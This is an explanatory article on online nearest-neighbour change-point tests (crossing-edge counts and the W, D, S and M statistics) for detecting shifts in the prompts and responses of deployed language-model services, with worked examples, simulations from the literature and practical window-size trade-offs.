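# Online nearest-neighbour tests for detecting shifts in the inputs and outputs of deployed models

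## What is being monitored, and what counts as a false alarm?

Change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with noticing, soon after it happens, that the process producing a stream of data has changed. It was used early on in factories, where an inspector tracked a summary figure for a production line and looked for a fault when the figure strayed further than chance would explain. Operators of machine-learning models have a similar problem after release, because a model, its users and the software around it all change. One family of methods, nearest-neighbour tests, compares recent observations with somewhat older ones by checking which observations lie closest to which. These tests raise an alarm when the closest neighbours of recent observations are other recent observations more often than chance would explain.

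A language-model service might receive a million requests a day, or about twelve a second. For each request, the operator runs the prompt and the response separately through an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector called an embedding, usually of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The prompt embeddings and the response embeddings form two streams, or sequences of observations that arrive one after another. The operator might also average the embeddings over each batch of 1,000 requests, which gives a slower stream of 1,000 observations a day, about one every 86 seconds.

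### Inputs, responses and performance

Three events could worry this operator. The prompts may change, for instance when students arrive at the start of a school term. The model may begin to respond differently to the same prompt. Or the quality of the service may fall. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out a notation that separates changes in a model's inputs from changes in its responses to them. An interaction at time t consists of a prompt P_t, a response R_t and any feedback U_t. The response is drawn from a distribution Q_t, conditional on the prompt and everything before it. A change in the inputs is a change in the distribution of P_t. A change in the model's response to a given input is a change in Q_t, which depends on the decoding rule, the document retrieval system and the rest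 of the deployment as well as the model's weights.

User prompts change over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries that users sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts into twelve periods and compared earlier prompts with later ones using MAUVE, which uses embeddings to score how similar two distributions are, from 0 to 1. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection.

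Responses to a fixed prompt change too, often without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a fixed prompt to 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve their models) every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities behind the first token of each reply and found 37 likely changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several modifications that deployed models undergo, including fine-tuning, storing weights at lower precision to save computation, and editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message).

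Some changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing bug that sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. A later load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A separate bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The company's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, and engineers deployed the routing fix thirty days after the bug appeared.

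It would be convenient to watch only the responses, since those are what users receive. But an operator who does so cannot tell a change in the prompts from a change in the model. The share of responses of type r is

P(r) = Σₓ p(x) q(r | x),

where p(x) is the share of prompts of type x and q(r | x) is the probability that the model gives response r to prompt x. Either factor can move the sum. Suppose that half the prompts are about programming, and that the model includes code in 90% of its answers to those and in 10% of its answers to the rest. Then 50% of all responses contain code. If programming prompts grow to three quarters of the traffic, the figure rises to 70%. It also rises to 70% if the prompts stay as they were and a new system prompt makes the model put code into half of its answers to everything else. An operator who records only whether a response contains code gets the same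 data in both cases.

Full embeddings carry more detail, which in practice may hint at whether the prompts or the model changed. They cannot establish which, because a changed model could in principle produce any distribution of responses from unchanged prompts. The two changes can also cancel. If programming prompts grow to three quarters of the total while the model includes code less often (in 60% of responses to programming prompts and 20% of responses to others), the overall share of responses with code stays at 50% and the operator's record of the responses shows no change.

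Monitoring the prompts as well as the responses helps somewhat to identify the cause of a shift. An alarm on the responses but not on the prompts suggests that the model has changed, though the test may have been too weak to detect a shift in the prompts. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by holding the prompt fixed, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes doing so with a standing set of prompts, but neither approach monitors real traffic.

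Performance is even harder to infer from the embeddings, because it depends on whether responses are right or useful. If a new law changes a tax rate, a response that gives the old rate becomes wrong, even if the input and output streams stay the same.

A larger shift in the inputs does not always do more harm. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one slice of WildChat and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an opponent whose training data included data from the test slice. Models trained on earlier periods lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost 87% and won 2%, even though the user groups were more similar by MAUVE score (0.61) than the periods were (0.54). Part of this contrast may come from the design, since the opponent in the time comparison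 had also trained on earlier months. Within the time comparison, loss rates did tend to rise with the size of the shift. Still, an operator who ranked the two kinds of shift by their size in embedding space would have expected the less harmful one to do more harm.

Operators need labels, meaning judgements of which responses were good, to measure a fall in performance directly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists missing ground-truth data and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers practitioners face. For the same reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats data shift and model performance as separate stages of monitoring, each with its own tests. Some methods, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk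 Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), need only a small number of human labels.

### Change-points, alarms and delay

The basic tool for detecting a shift is the two-sample test, a test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The analyst picks a statistic that tends to be large when the distributions differ, works out how large it gets by chance when they are the same, and rejects "same distribution" if chance would rarely produce a value at least as large as the one observed, conventionally less than 5% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, averaged each token's log probability within each of two sets of replies and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets' averages across tokens. They reshuffled the replies between the sets many times to learn how large a difference chance produces.

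*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several shift-detection tests on image datasets with artificial shifts. It applied each test offline to samples of fixed size, ranging from 10 to 10,000 images.

A live stream has no fixed sample, and the operator does not know when to look. Chen (2016), in *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors*, uses the standard model for this situation. The observations Y₁, Y₂, … satisfy

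Yᵢ ~ F₀ for i = 1, …, τ − 1,
Yᵢ ~ F₁ for i = τ, τ + 1, …,

where F₀ and F₁ are two different distributions and τ is the change-point, the time at which F₁ takes over. The operator knows none of the three. Chen puts no restriction on the form of F₀ or F₁, but does assume that observations are independent over time, which a user who sends five follow-up questions in a row plainly violates.

Real incidents fit this model only roughly. When a bug affects 0.8% of requests, F₁ is a mixture that is about 99% F₀. A service with a million requests a day would produce 8,000 bad responses daily, but 200 consecutive requests would contain only one or two on average. An incident may also have no single τ. In spring 2026, three separate changes to the programming tool Claude Code each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*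 describes the combined effect as broad, inconsistent degradation that was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

A stopping rule determines when to raise the alarm, using only the data seen so far. Typically the operator computes a statistic after each new observation and raises the alarm at the first time T when it exceeds a threshold b. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected value of T when nothing ever changes; Chen writes it E∞(T). The detection delay, T − τ, is the time from a real change at τ to the alarm. A good rule has a long ARL and a short expected delay, where the expectation excludes runs in which the alarm came before the change.

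The ARL counts observations, so its meaning in hours depends on what the operator treats as one observation. Chen mentions 10,000 as a possible target. With a million requests a day and one observation per request, that allows a false alarm about every 14 minutes. With one observation per batch of 1,000, it allows one every ten days. It is also only an average, and by itself puts no cap on the chance of a false alarm on a particular day. (Chen calls the aim "false discovery control", a phrase that elsewhere refers to the share of declared changes that are false. What the method fixes in advance is the ARL.)

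A false alarm here is one raised while every observation so far has followed F₀. If students arriving in September change the mix of prompts and set off an alarm, that alarm is correct, even if the model serves them well and the operator finds the alarm a nuisance. An operator can therefore hold the ARL exactly at its target and still get many alarms that are not worth acting on, especially given how far WildChat's prompts moved within about a year.

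### Why a 5% test cannot simply run forever

If the operator tests each new batch at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. For m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for ten tests and 99.4% for a hundred. With 1,000 batches a day, about fifty will trigger false alarms.

Successive tests on a sliding window of recent data share observations, so they are not independent, and false alarms build up more slowly than they would across independent tests. A simulation in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives a sense of the difference. It used sequences of 120 observations without any change, and thresholds that gave close to 5% false alarms at one prespecified split of the sequence. When Song applied those thresholds to the largest value of the statistic over 73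 candidate splits, the false-alarm rate rose to between 30% and 51%, depending on the statistic and the dimension of the data, compared with the 98% expected from 73 independent tests.

Over an unlimited stream, though, the overlap between windows does not prevent a false alarm. Windows far enough apart share no observations, so if the observations are independent, the stream contains infinitely many independent tests, each with the same chance of a false alarm. With probability one, at least one of them eventually rejects.

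Sequential methods let the operator choose the average time between false alarms, the average run length (ARL), but a longer ARL means slower detection. As a simple example, suppose each batch yields a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 0 before the change and 2 after it, and the alarm goes off whenever a single score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.64, the ARL is 20 batches, and the alarm takes 1.6 batches on average to detect a change. Raising the threshold to 3.09 increases the ARL to 1,000 batches, or one day, and the average delay to about 7 batches, or ten minutes. At 3.72, the ARL is ten days and the delay is 23 batches, a little over half an hour. Rules that accumulate evidence over several batches can detect a change sooner for the same ARL, but raising their threshold also makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

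An operator could ask for something stricter, say a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the service runs. Song describes one way to do this, which is to start a new test at each time s, give it a probability α_s of ever raising a false alarm, and keep the sum of all the α_s at or below 5%. For an infinite series of α_s to have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero, so detecting a change in the third year takes much stronger evidence than detecting the same change in the first week. An ARL target avoids this because the threshold can stay constant.

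### The appeal of nearest neighbours

To set any of these thresholds, the operator has to know how the statistic behaves when nothing changes. Many classical methods derive this from a model of the data, such as a normal distribution F₀ with a known covariance. Nobody has a credible model of that kind for the embeddings of a million prompts a day. Nearest-neighbour methods need only a distance between any two observations, which is enough to find each observation's nearest neighbours. If two groups come from the same distribution, they are well mixed, and many observations will have their nearest neighbours in the other group. Chen's method also works for images or social networks if someone can define a sensible distance between them. It needs no labels, which matters for a service whose responses mostly go ungraded.

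The distance must reflect the change, and this depends more on the choice of embedding model than on the choice of test. Song proves that if a fixed transformation of the data has the same distribution before and after a change, then any test that uses only the transformed data and has a false-alarm probability of at most α detects the change with probability at most α. For example, a deployed model might start to give wrong drug doses in sentences that are otherwise unchanged. If the embedding model maps the right and wrong versions to nearly the same vector, the distances give a nearest-neighbour test almost no information about the error.

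## How does a nearest-neighbour graph compare two samples?

Suppose an operator splits 200 consecutive prompt embeddings at one moment into an older and a newer group. Comparing the groups is an ordinary two-sample problem. Schilling (1986), in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, and Henze (1988), in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test Based on the Number of Nearest Neighbor Type Coincidences*, independently proposed the test that later monitoring methods build on.

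### Counting crossing edges

The analyst pools the two groups and draws an edge from each observation to the k observations closest to it, whichever group they belong to, where k is a small number such as 1 or 5. This produces a k-nearest-neighbour graph with nk edges, where n is the total number of observations. The analyst then counts the crossing edges, which join an older observation to a newer one in either direction. Since groups from the same distribution are well mixed, unusually few crossing edges are evidence that the distributions differ.

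Schilling used the share of edges that stay within a group, and Henze used their number. Since the graph always has nk edges, both are equivalent to counting the crossing edges. Henze's result covers any distance that comes from a norm, not just Euclidean distance. Each observation needs a definite list of neighbours, so Schilling puts tied observations in random order.

For a small example, let each observation be a single number and let k = 1. The older group is 0.0, 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 and 3.0, and the newer group is 9.0, 9.6 and 10.7. The eight edges are

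0.0 → 0.9, 0.9 → 1.4, 1.4 → 0.9, 2.1 → 1.4, 3.0 → 2.1,
9.0 → 9.6, 9.6 → 9.0, 10.7 → 9.6.

None of them crosses. To find out how surprising that is, the analyst keeps the graph fixed and randomly shuffles the labels "older" and "newer" over the eight observations. The distribution of the count over all such shuffles is the permutation null. The analyst doesn't need to rebuild the graph for each shuffle because it depends on the values of the observations and not on their order, as Chen and Zhang (2015) point out in *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection*.

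There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight observations are "newer". If nothing has changed and the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not alter their joint distribution, all 56 are equally likely. The graph has two separate pieces, one with five observations and one with three, and any piece that contains both labels has at least one crossing edge. Only one choice therefore gives no crossing edges, the one in which the three newer observations make up the smaller piece. The chance of a result this extreme is 1/56, or about 1.8%.

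### The mean and variance of the count

With larger samples there are too many relabellings to list, so it helps to have formulas. Call the number of crossing edges C and the group sizes n₁ (older) and n₂ (newer). Random labels put the two ends of any given edge in different groups with probability 2n₁n₂/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying by the nk edges gives

E(C) = 2k n₁n₂/(n − 1),

which is 30/7, or about 4.3, in the example.

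The variance depends on the shape of the graph. Chen gives it for twice the count; for C itself it is

Var(C) = n₁n₂/(n − 1) × [h(m + k − 2k²/(n − 1)) + (1 − h)v],
where h = 4(n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)/((n − 2)(n − 3)).

Here m is the average number of mutual neighbours per observation, and v is the variance of the in-degree, the number of edges that point to an observation.

Two observations are mutual neighbours if each is among the other's k nearest. The two edges between them either both cross between groups or both stay within one. Mutual neighbours therefore make the count more variable, much as counting one coin toss twice makes a tally of heads more variable.

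Two observations share a neighbour if both point to the same third observation. If a shuffle puts that third observation in the smaller group, both edges will probably cross, and if it lands in the larger group, probably neither will. Shared neighbours therefore also add variance when the group sizes differ. Schilling showed that with equal groups their contribution vanishes in large samples. Sharing increases as the edges fall more unevenly on the observations, and v measures this unevenness. With 180 older and 20 newer observations, h is about 0.35, so v has a weight of about 0.65.

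In the example, 0.9 and 1.4 are mutual neighbours, as are 9.0 and 9.6. Four of the eight observations have one mutual neighbour each, so m = 0.5. The in-degrees are 0, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0, so v = 0.75. The variance comes to 2.67 and the standard deviation to 1.63. The crossing-edge statistic Z is the shortfall in standard deviations:

Z = (E(C) − C)/√Var(C) = 4.29/1.63 = 2.62.

A large positive Z means that fewer edges cross between the groups than expected by chance. In large samples with no difference between the groups, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the chance of a value above 2.62 would be about 0.4%. The exact figure was 1.8%, so eight observations are too few for the approximation to be accurate. Schilling's simulations suggest that the approximation works well with 50 to 100 observations in up to about three dimensions, and adequately with around 200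 in up to about ten.

Schilling also tried the test on real measurements, the sepal lengths and widths of 50 irises from each of two similar species. The measurements of the two species overlap heavily. With k = 3, 60% of the edges joined irises of the same species, which was 2.7 standard deviations above the 49.5% expected by chance. With k = 10, the share was almost the same, at 61.5%, but it was 5.5 standard deviations above chance because the graph had more than three times as many edges.

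### Why the count fails when the spread changes

In theory the crossing count detects any difference at all. Schilling proved that for any two different distributions in a fixed dimension, the probability of detection tends to 1 as the samples grow. Let f and g be the densities of the older and newer distributions, and λ₁ and λ₂ the shares of observations in each group. In very large samples an observation's neighbours are so close to it that f and g are practically constant between them, and the share of edges that cross tends to

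2λ₁λ₂ ∫ f(x)g(x)/(λ₁f(x) + λ₂g(x)) dx.

The integrand is a weighted harmonic mean of f and g. It never exceeds the corresponding weighted average, λ₂f(x) + λ₁g(x), which integrates to 1. So the integral is 1 if the distributions are the same and less than 1 otherwise. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, proved a similar result for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the observations.

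The argument holds only if nearest neighbours are close together, and in high dimensions they usually aren't unless the sample is very large. Schilling's simulations showed a problem even in ten dimensions. With 100 normally distributed observations per group, the test detected a mean shift of one standard deviation in 43% to 67% of trials, depending on k. When the newer group had a standard deviation 10% larger in every dimension, the test detected the difference in 5% to 7% of trials, about the same as its 5% false-alarm rate.

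In *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, Chen and Friedman (2013) simulated two groups of 1,000 observations in 100 dimensions, with means a distance of 1 apart. The crossing count on a minimum spanning tree usually detected this difference. When they also made the second group's standard deviation 10% larger, the test usually missed the difference, even though the groups now differed more.

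In a typical run, 979 of the tree's links crossed between the two groups, close to the 1,000 expected by chance. But 991 links joined two members of the narrower group and only 29 joined two members of the wider group, compared with about 500 expected for each. The excess in the narrower group nearly cancelled the shortfall in the wider one, so the number of crossing links stayed close to 1,000.

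If two independent observations come from normal distributions with the same mean and with standard deviations σ and σ′ in each of d dimensions, the squared distance between them averages d(σ² + σ′²). With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the average is 2.00d for two observations from the narrower distribution, 2.21d for one from each, and 2.42d for two from the wider distribution. The gaps between these averages grow in proportion to d, while the random variation around them grows only in proportion to √d. When d is large enough, the nearest neighbours of an observation from the wider distribution will therefore almost always come from the narrower one.

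The same effect can occur in two dimensions if there are few outer points. Suppose four older points lie near the centre, at (1, 0), (0, 1.1), (−1.2, 0) and (0, −1.3), and four newer points lie further out, at (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10). With k = 1, each newer point's nearest neighbour is an older point about 9 units away, because the closest other newer point is 14.1 units away. Each older point's nearest neighbour is another older point. Four edges therefore cross between the groups, compared with an expected 4.6, and Z is only 0.41 even though the groups do not overlap.

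The outer circle can hold at most six points without any two being closer to each other than to the centre. On an ordinary sphere the limit is 12, and in 24 dimensions it is 196,560. Chen and Friedman estimate it at about 10¹⁰ in 30 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 65. These estimates are too high because their calculation ignores the gaps between the points. Points placed at random also come close to each other long before the surface is full. Even so, in 100 dimensions only about one random pair in 20 million is closer together than the radius, and a set of 200 observations contains only 19,900 pairs.

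The operator of a language-model service would want to know about a change in spread, because it might mean that users are asking about a wider range of subjects or that the model is giving more uniform answers.

### Keeping the two groups' counts apart

Chen and Friedman's remedy was to leave the graph alone and stop adding the two within-group counts together. Let R₁ be the number of edges within the older group and R₂ the number within the newer one. Their statistic S measures how far the pair (R₁, R₂) lies from its average under the permutation null, in any direction, after allowing for the variances and covariance of the two counts. Chu and Chen (2018), in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data*, carried this over to the directed nearest-neighbour graph and showed that S splits into two parts:

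S = W² + D².

W is the standardized version of a weighted sum of the counts,

R_w = [(n₂ − 1)R₁ + (n₁ − 1)R₂]/(n − 2),

and D is the standardized version of the difference R₁ − R₂. To standardize a count, one subtracts its mean under the permutation null and divides by its standard deviation. W and D are uncorrelated under that null.

W becomes large when points in both groups are linked mostly to others in their own group, as tends to happen after a shift in the mean. The weights compensate for group size. Points in a small group have fewer possible neighbours within it, so each edge inside that group counts for more.

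D has a simple interpretation on a directed graph. Every observation has exactly k outgoing edges, so kn₁ is the sum of R₁ and the number of edges that run from older to newer observations. Likewise, kn₂ is the sum of R₂ and the number that run from newer to older. Since R₁ − R₂ averages k(n₁ − n₂) under the permutation null, subtracting one equation from the other gives

(R₁ − R₂) − k(n₁ − n₂) = (edges from newer to older) − (edges from older to newer).

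D compares the number of crossing edges in each direction. In high dimensions, D is positive if the newer group is more spread out, because its members point to the older group but receive few edges in return, and negative if the newer group is narrower. The variance of R₁ − R₂ is n₁n₂v/(n − 1), which is zero if every observation has the same in-degree. D and S are then undefined, though Chu and Chen describe this as very rare. A few hubs (observations with a very high in-degree) can make v large and D less sensitive.

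The original crossing count turns out to be a mixture of the two parts. A little algebra gives

R₁ + R₂ = 2R_w + [(n₁ − n₂)/(n − 2)](R₁ − R₂).

When the groups are equal in size, the last term is zero and Z equals W. Otherwise, Z also depends on the difference R₁ − R₂. If only the mean has shifted, this difference is mostly noise, and it can be large enough to hide the shift.

Chen, Chen and Su (2016) introduced W in *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* after running into this problem. They simulated two groups of 50 observations in 50 dimensions with different means, then doubled the size of one group. The crossing count detected the difference less often on all but the sparsest of the 15 graphs they tried, even though there was more data. On a graph made from five spanning trees, the standard deviation of the count rose by a factor of 1.85 on average,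 compared with about 1.22 expected from the larger sample alone. W detected the difference more often with the extra observations. Unequal group sizes matter for monitoring because the newer group is always small just after a change.

Chu and Chen also define a statistic that takes the larger of the two parts instead of adding their squares:

M = max(|D|, W).

M uses the absolute value of D because the spread can change in either direction. Negative values of W, which mean that the groups are more mixed than expected by chance, don't affect M but do affect S, which squares W. An operator who cares more about shifts in the mean can multiply W by a constant above 1 before taking the maximum.

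The following table gives all five statistics for the two small examples, the separate clusters on a line and the ring of newer points around a cluster of older ones.

| Statistic | What it mainly responds to | Separate clusters | Ring around a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Too few crossing edges | 2.62 | 0.41 |
| W | Both groups keeping to themselves, with weights for group size | 2.72 | 0.41 |
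| D | A difference in spread, in high dimensions | 0 | 2.16 |
| S | Either kind of difference | 7.38 | 4.83 |
| M | Either kind of difference | 2.72 | 2.16 |

S is on a different scale from the other statistics because it is a sum of squares. In large samples with no change, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. Eight observations are too few to rely on that figure, but the table still shows that D detects the ring and that Z and W barely do.

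A simulation in *Cursive* (Chen, 2026) shows a much starker difference. Each group had 100 observations, and the ratio of their standard deviations was 1 + 1/√d, which shrinks towards 1 as the dimension d grows. In 30,000 dimensions, S still detected the difference in spread almost every time, while the crossing count's detection rate fell substantially.

### When the count detects a change but misplaces it

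If the time of a change is unknown, an analyst can compute a statistic at many candidate splits of the same graph, instead of one fixed split, and take the split with the largest value as the estimated time of the change. Song used this kind of scan in a simulation where the crossing count failed in a less obvious way.

Each simulated sequence had 120 observations in 200 dimensions. The first 60 came from a standard normal distribution, and each of the last 60 was a standard normal vector multiplied by a random factor, 0.65 with probability 0.8 and about 1.82 otherwise. Song chose these factors to keep the mean and covariance the same. Most of the last 60 observations lay closer to the centre than the first 60, and a few lay much further out. The graph linked two observations if either was among the other's five nearest neighbours. The scans covered the splits from 24 to 96, with thresholds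 set for 5% false alarms.

The crossing-edge scan raised an alarm in 499 of 500 sequences, but its median estimate of the change-point was 34, when the true change-point was 60. Half of its estimates fell between 33 and 35. At the true split, every sequence had more crossing edges than expected, whereas the test is designed to detect fewer.

Song kept the same graphs and changed only the statistic. The scan based on S detected all 500 changes, with a median estimate of 61 and half of its estimates between 60 and 62, while the scan based on W detected only 2. At the true split, the median D was −5.93, so almost all the evidence came from the imbalance between the two groups.

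A rough count explains the early peak. In 200 dimensions, the typical distance is about 13 between two of the inner observations from after the change, 17 between one of those and an observation from before the change, and 20 between two observations from before it. Nearly every observation in the sequence therefore has its nearest neighbours among the inner ones. Suppose that this holds without exception, and treat the graph as directed with k = 5. For any split t up to 60, the crossing edges are then the 5t edges that start from the t older observations. The expected number is 10t(120 − t)/119, so the shortfall is

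5t(121 − 2t)/119.

This is about 77 edges at t = 30 and 2.5 at t = 60. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is larger for unequal groups, moves the peak a little later.

The same approximation gives values of W close to zero at every split up to the true one. The crossing-edge scan therefore succeeded because of the difference R₁ − R₂. This difference affects Z only when the groups differ in size, so it had no effect at the true split, where they were equal.

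An operator who used such a scan to date an incident could lose time investigating the wrong deployments. If each observation summarized a batch of 1,000 requests and the model received a million requests a day, a change-point estimated 26 observations too early would lead the operator to deployments made about 37 minutes before the real cause.

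## How is the test run on a live stream?

To monitor a live stream, the operator repeats the two-sample test each time an observation arrives. Chen compared three ways of doing this and recommended one that uses only the L most recent observations.

### One update, step by step

Monitoring starts from a historical sample of N0 observations that contains no change. Chen advises using prior knowledge to establish this or running an offline change-point test on the sample. N0 should be at least L, so that the first window is full. If the offline test finds no change, that means only that the sample looks stable, so if the model was giving bad answers throughout, the monitor will treat them as normal.

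Each new observation then sets off the same five steps:

1. Add the new observation to the window and remove the oldest.
2. Compute the distance from the new observation to each of the others, and find its k nearest neighbours.
3. Update the other observations' neighbours. Some will be closer to the new observation than to one of their current neighbours, and some will have lost a neighbour when the oldest observation left.
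4. Compute the statistic (Z, W, S or M) at every allowed split t of the window.
5. Compare the largest value with the threshold b. If it is higher, raise the alarm and take the split that produced it as the estimated time of the change.

Take the eight numbers from the earlier example, in order of arrival: 0.0, 0.9, 1.4, 2.1, 3.0, 9.0, 9.6 and 10.7. Let L = 8 and k = 1, and suppose that 10.0 arrives next. The value 0.0 leaves the window. No other observation pointed to it, so only its own edge disappears. The new value points to 9.6, and both 9.6 and 10.7 switch their edges to the new value because it is closer than their old neighbours. If each group must have at least two observations, there are five allowed splits:

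| Older / newer observations | 2 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing edges | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1.80 | 2.01 | 2.64 | 2.01 | 1.06 |

The maximum Z is 2.64, at the split between 3.0 and 9.0, where the jump occurred. Thresholds for Z are usually around 4, so this would not raise an alarm. A window of eight is too short to be useful with k = 1, since even perfect separation produces only 2.64 here.

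Many users send identical prompts, such as "hello", whose embeddings are at distance zero from each other, which creates ties between nearest neighbours. As Song notes, the permutation null requires a tie-breaking rule that ignores time order. A program that replaces a neighbour only when the new observation is strictly closer favours older observations, which violates this requirement. Breaking ties at random avoids the problem.

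### Choosing L, k, n0 and n1

With a longer window, the test can detect smaller changes. In Chen's simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the test detected a mean shift of 2.2 with a window of 200 about as often as it detected a shift of 4.5 with a window of 50. A longer window also requires more computation and a longer historical sample.

A larger k gives the test more edges to count, which helps up to a point. Chen suggests running the test with several values of k at once, since this takes little computation. But Song points out that the calibration also has to account for searching over graph densities. For example, if three monitors each have an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 observations, the first false alarm from any of them could come after about 3,300 on average.

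The limits n0 and n1 are the smallest and largest sizes allowed for the newer group. (The setting n1 is different from n₁ in the variance formula, which was the size of the older group.) A small n0 lets the test check for a change sooner, but Chen advises against a value as low as 1 because the statistic fluctuates too much at the ends of the window. Very small groups are also a problem when k is large. If the newer group has three observations and k = 5, at least three of each newer observation's five nearest neighbours must be older, however large the change.

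Chen often used n0 = 3 with the crossing count. Chu and Chen found that their threshold formulas for W and M, with L = 200, were accurate when n0 was 35 or more. The operator with a million requests a day receives 35 requests in three seconds, but 35 batches of 1,000 take 50 minutes.

n1 is usually L − n0, which leaves at least n0 observations in the older group too. With a smaller n1, the test searches fewer splits but stops checking the true split sooner.

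### Three stopping rules

Chen's three rules differ in which observations enter the graph and which splits the test checks at time n:

| Rule | Observations in the graph | Splits checked |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | All n so far | n0 ≤ t ≤ n − n0 |
| T₂ | All n so far | n − n1 ≤ t ≤ n − n0 |
| T₃ | The latest L | n − n1 ≤ t ≤ n − n0 |

To test whether discarding old data, as T₃ does, is wasteful, Chen simulated streams of normally distributed observations whose mean shifted by a distance of 2. Each stream had 200 historical observations, and the shift came at the start of monitoring or 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 observations later. The window was L = 200, with n0 = 3, n1 = 197 and k = 1 or 3. Chen set each rule's threshold by simulation to give an ARL of 2,000 and ran 1,000 streams for each change time.

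When the change came early, T₃ was slower than the other two rules. As the change moved later, T₃'s delay stayed almost the same, while the delays of T₁ and T₂ grew substantially. When the change came 1,500 observations into monitoring, T₃ was clearly faster. Part of the reason is that the newer group becomes a tiny share of the data under T₁ and T₂. The distribution of Z then develops a long lower tail and a short upper one, so Z rarely crosses a fixed threshold. Thresholds that vary with n might fix this, but Chen left them for future work.

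At twelve requests a second, 1,500 observations arrive in about two minutes. In a service that runs for months, almost all changes will happen much later than that, so T₃ is the natural choice if these results carry over to real traffic.

### What happens to a missed change

The disadvantage of T₃ is that it can detect a change only for a limited time. Once L observations have arrived since the change, the window contains only post-change data, all from the same distribution, so the test can no longer detect the change. With one observation per request and L = 200, this happens after about 17 seconds.

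The routing bug described earlier went unfixed for thirty days. A monitor with a 17-second window could have detected it only when it began and when the load-balancing change made it worse, because the faulty traffic would have looked normal in between.

Missed changes also distort the average detection delay. Suppose a rule with an ARL of 10,000 misses 10% of changes and detects the rest after an average of 60 observations. After a miss, the next alarm is due to chance and comes roughly 10,000 observations later. The average delay is then about 1,050 observations, although a typical delay is still around 60. Reporting misses separately is more informative, as *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) does for a monitor with a window of only ten observations.

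T₁ is less affected by this problem because the true split remains a candidate and the newer group keeps growing. T₂ keeps the old data but stops checking the true split after n1 observations.

An operator who uses T₃ could run a second monitor with a much longer window, or compare recent traffic with a fixed sample from a period when the service was known to work well. A fixed sample would keep both lasting faults and harmless changes visible, so the operator would have to replace it whenever users' habits changed.

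The test is also poor at catching slow drift. If the mix of prompts changes steadily over a week, a 17-second window covers about 1/35,000 of the change, which is far too little to detect.

### Requests, sessions or batches

The window's duration depends on what the operator counts as one observation. The table assumes a million requests a day and five requests per session.

| One observation | Window of 200 | Wait for n0 = 3 | ARL of 10,000 |
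|---|---|---|---|
| A request | 17 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| A session | 86 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 72 minutes |
| A batch of 1,000 requests | 4.8 hours | 4.3 minutes | 10 days |

Treating each request as a separate observation allows the fastest alarms, but a user's follow-up questions tend to be close neighbours, so the observations are not independent. Combining each session into one observation removes that source of dependence, though the operator then has to wait for a session to end before adding it to the stream.

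Averaging the embeddings in a batch makes small, persistent faults easier to see. Suppose a fault moves 0.8% of response embeddings by a distance δ in the same direction. The batch average moves by only 0.008δ, but averaging 1,000 independent responses also divides the random noise by about 32. The ratio of shift to noise is then about a quarter of the ratio for a single response that moved by δ. If the fault affects 16% of responses, the ratio is about five times that of the single response.

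Averaging also hides some changes. In Song's simulation, for example, the change for which the crossing count was misleading left the mean and covariance the same. Averages of 1,000 such observations would be close to normally distributed before and after the change, so a test on them would have almost nothing to detect. Batching also makes the window long enough to include ordinary differences between morning and afternoon traffic.

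Chen's own application to real data used a still larger unit, the network of who called whom in a day. The phone records came from 106 people at a university between July 2004 and June 2005. An offline test found no change in the first 50 days, so Chen used these as the historical sample, with L = 50 and n0 = 3, and then replayed the remaining days as if they were arriving live.

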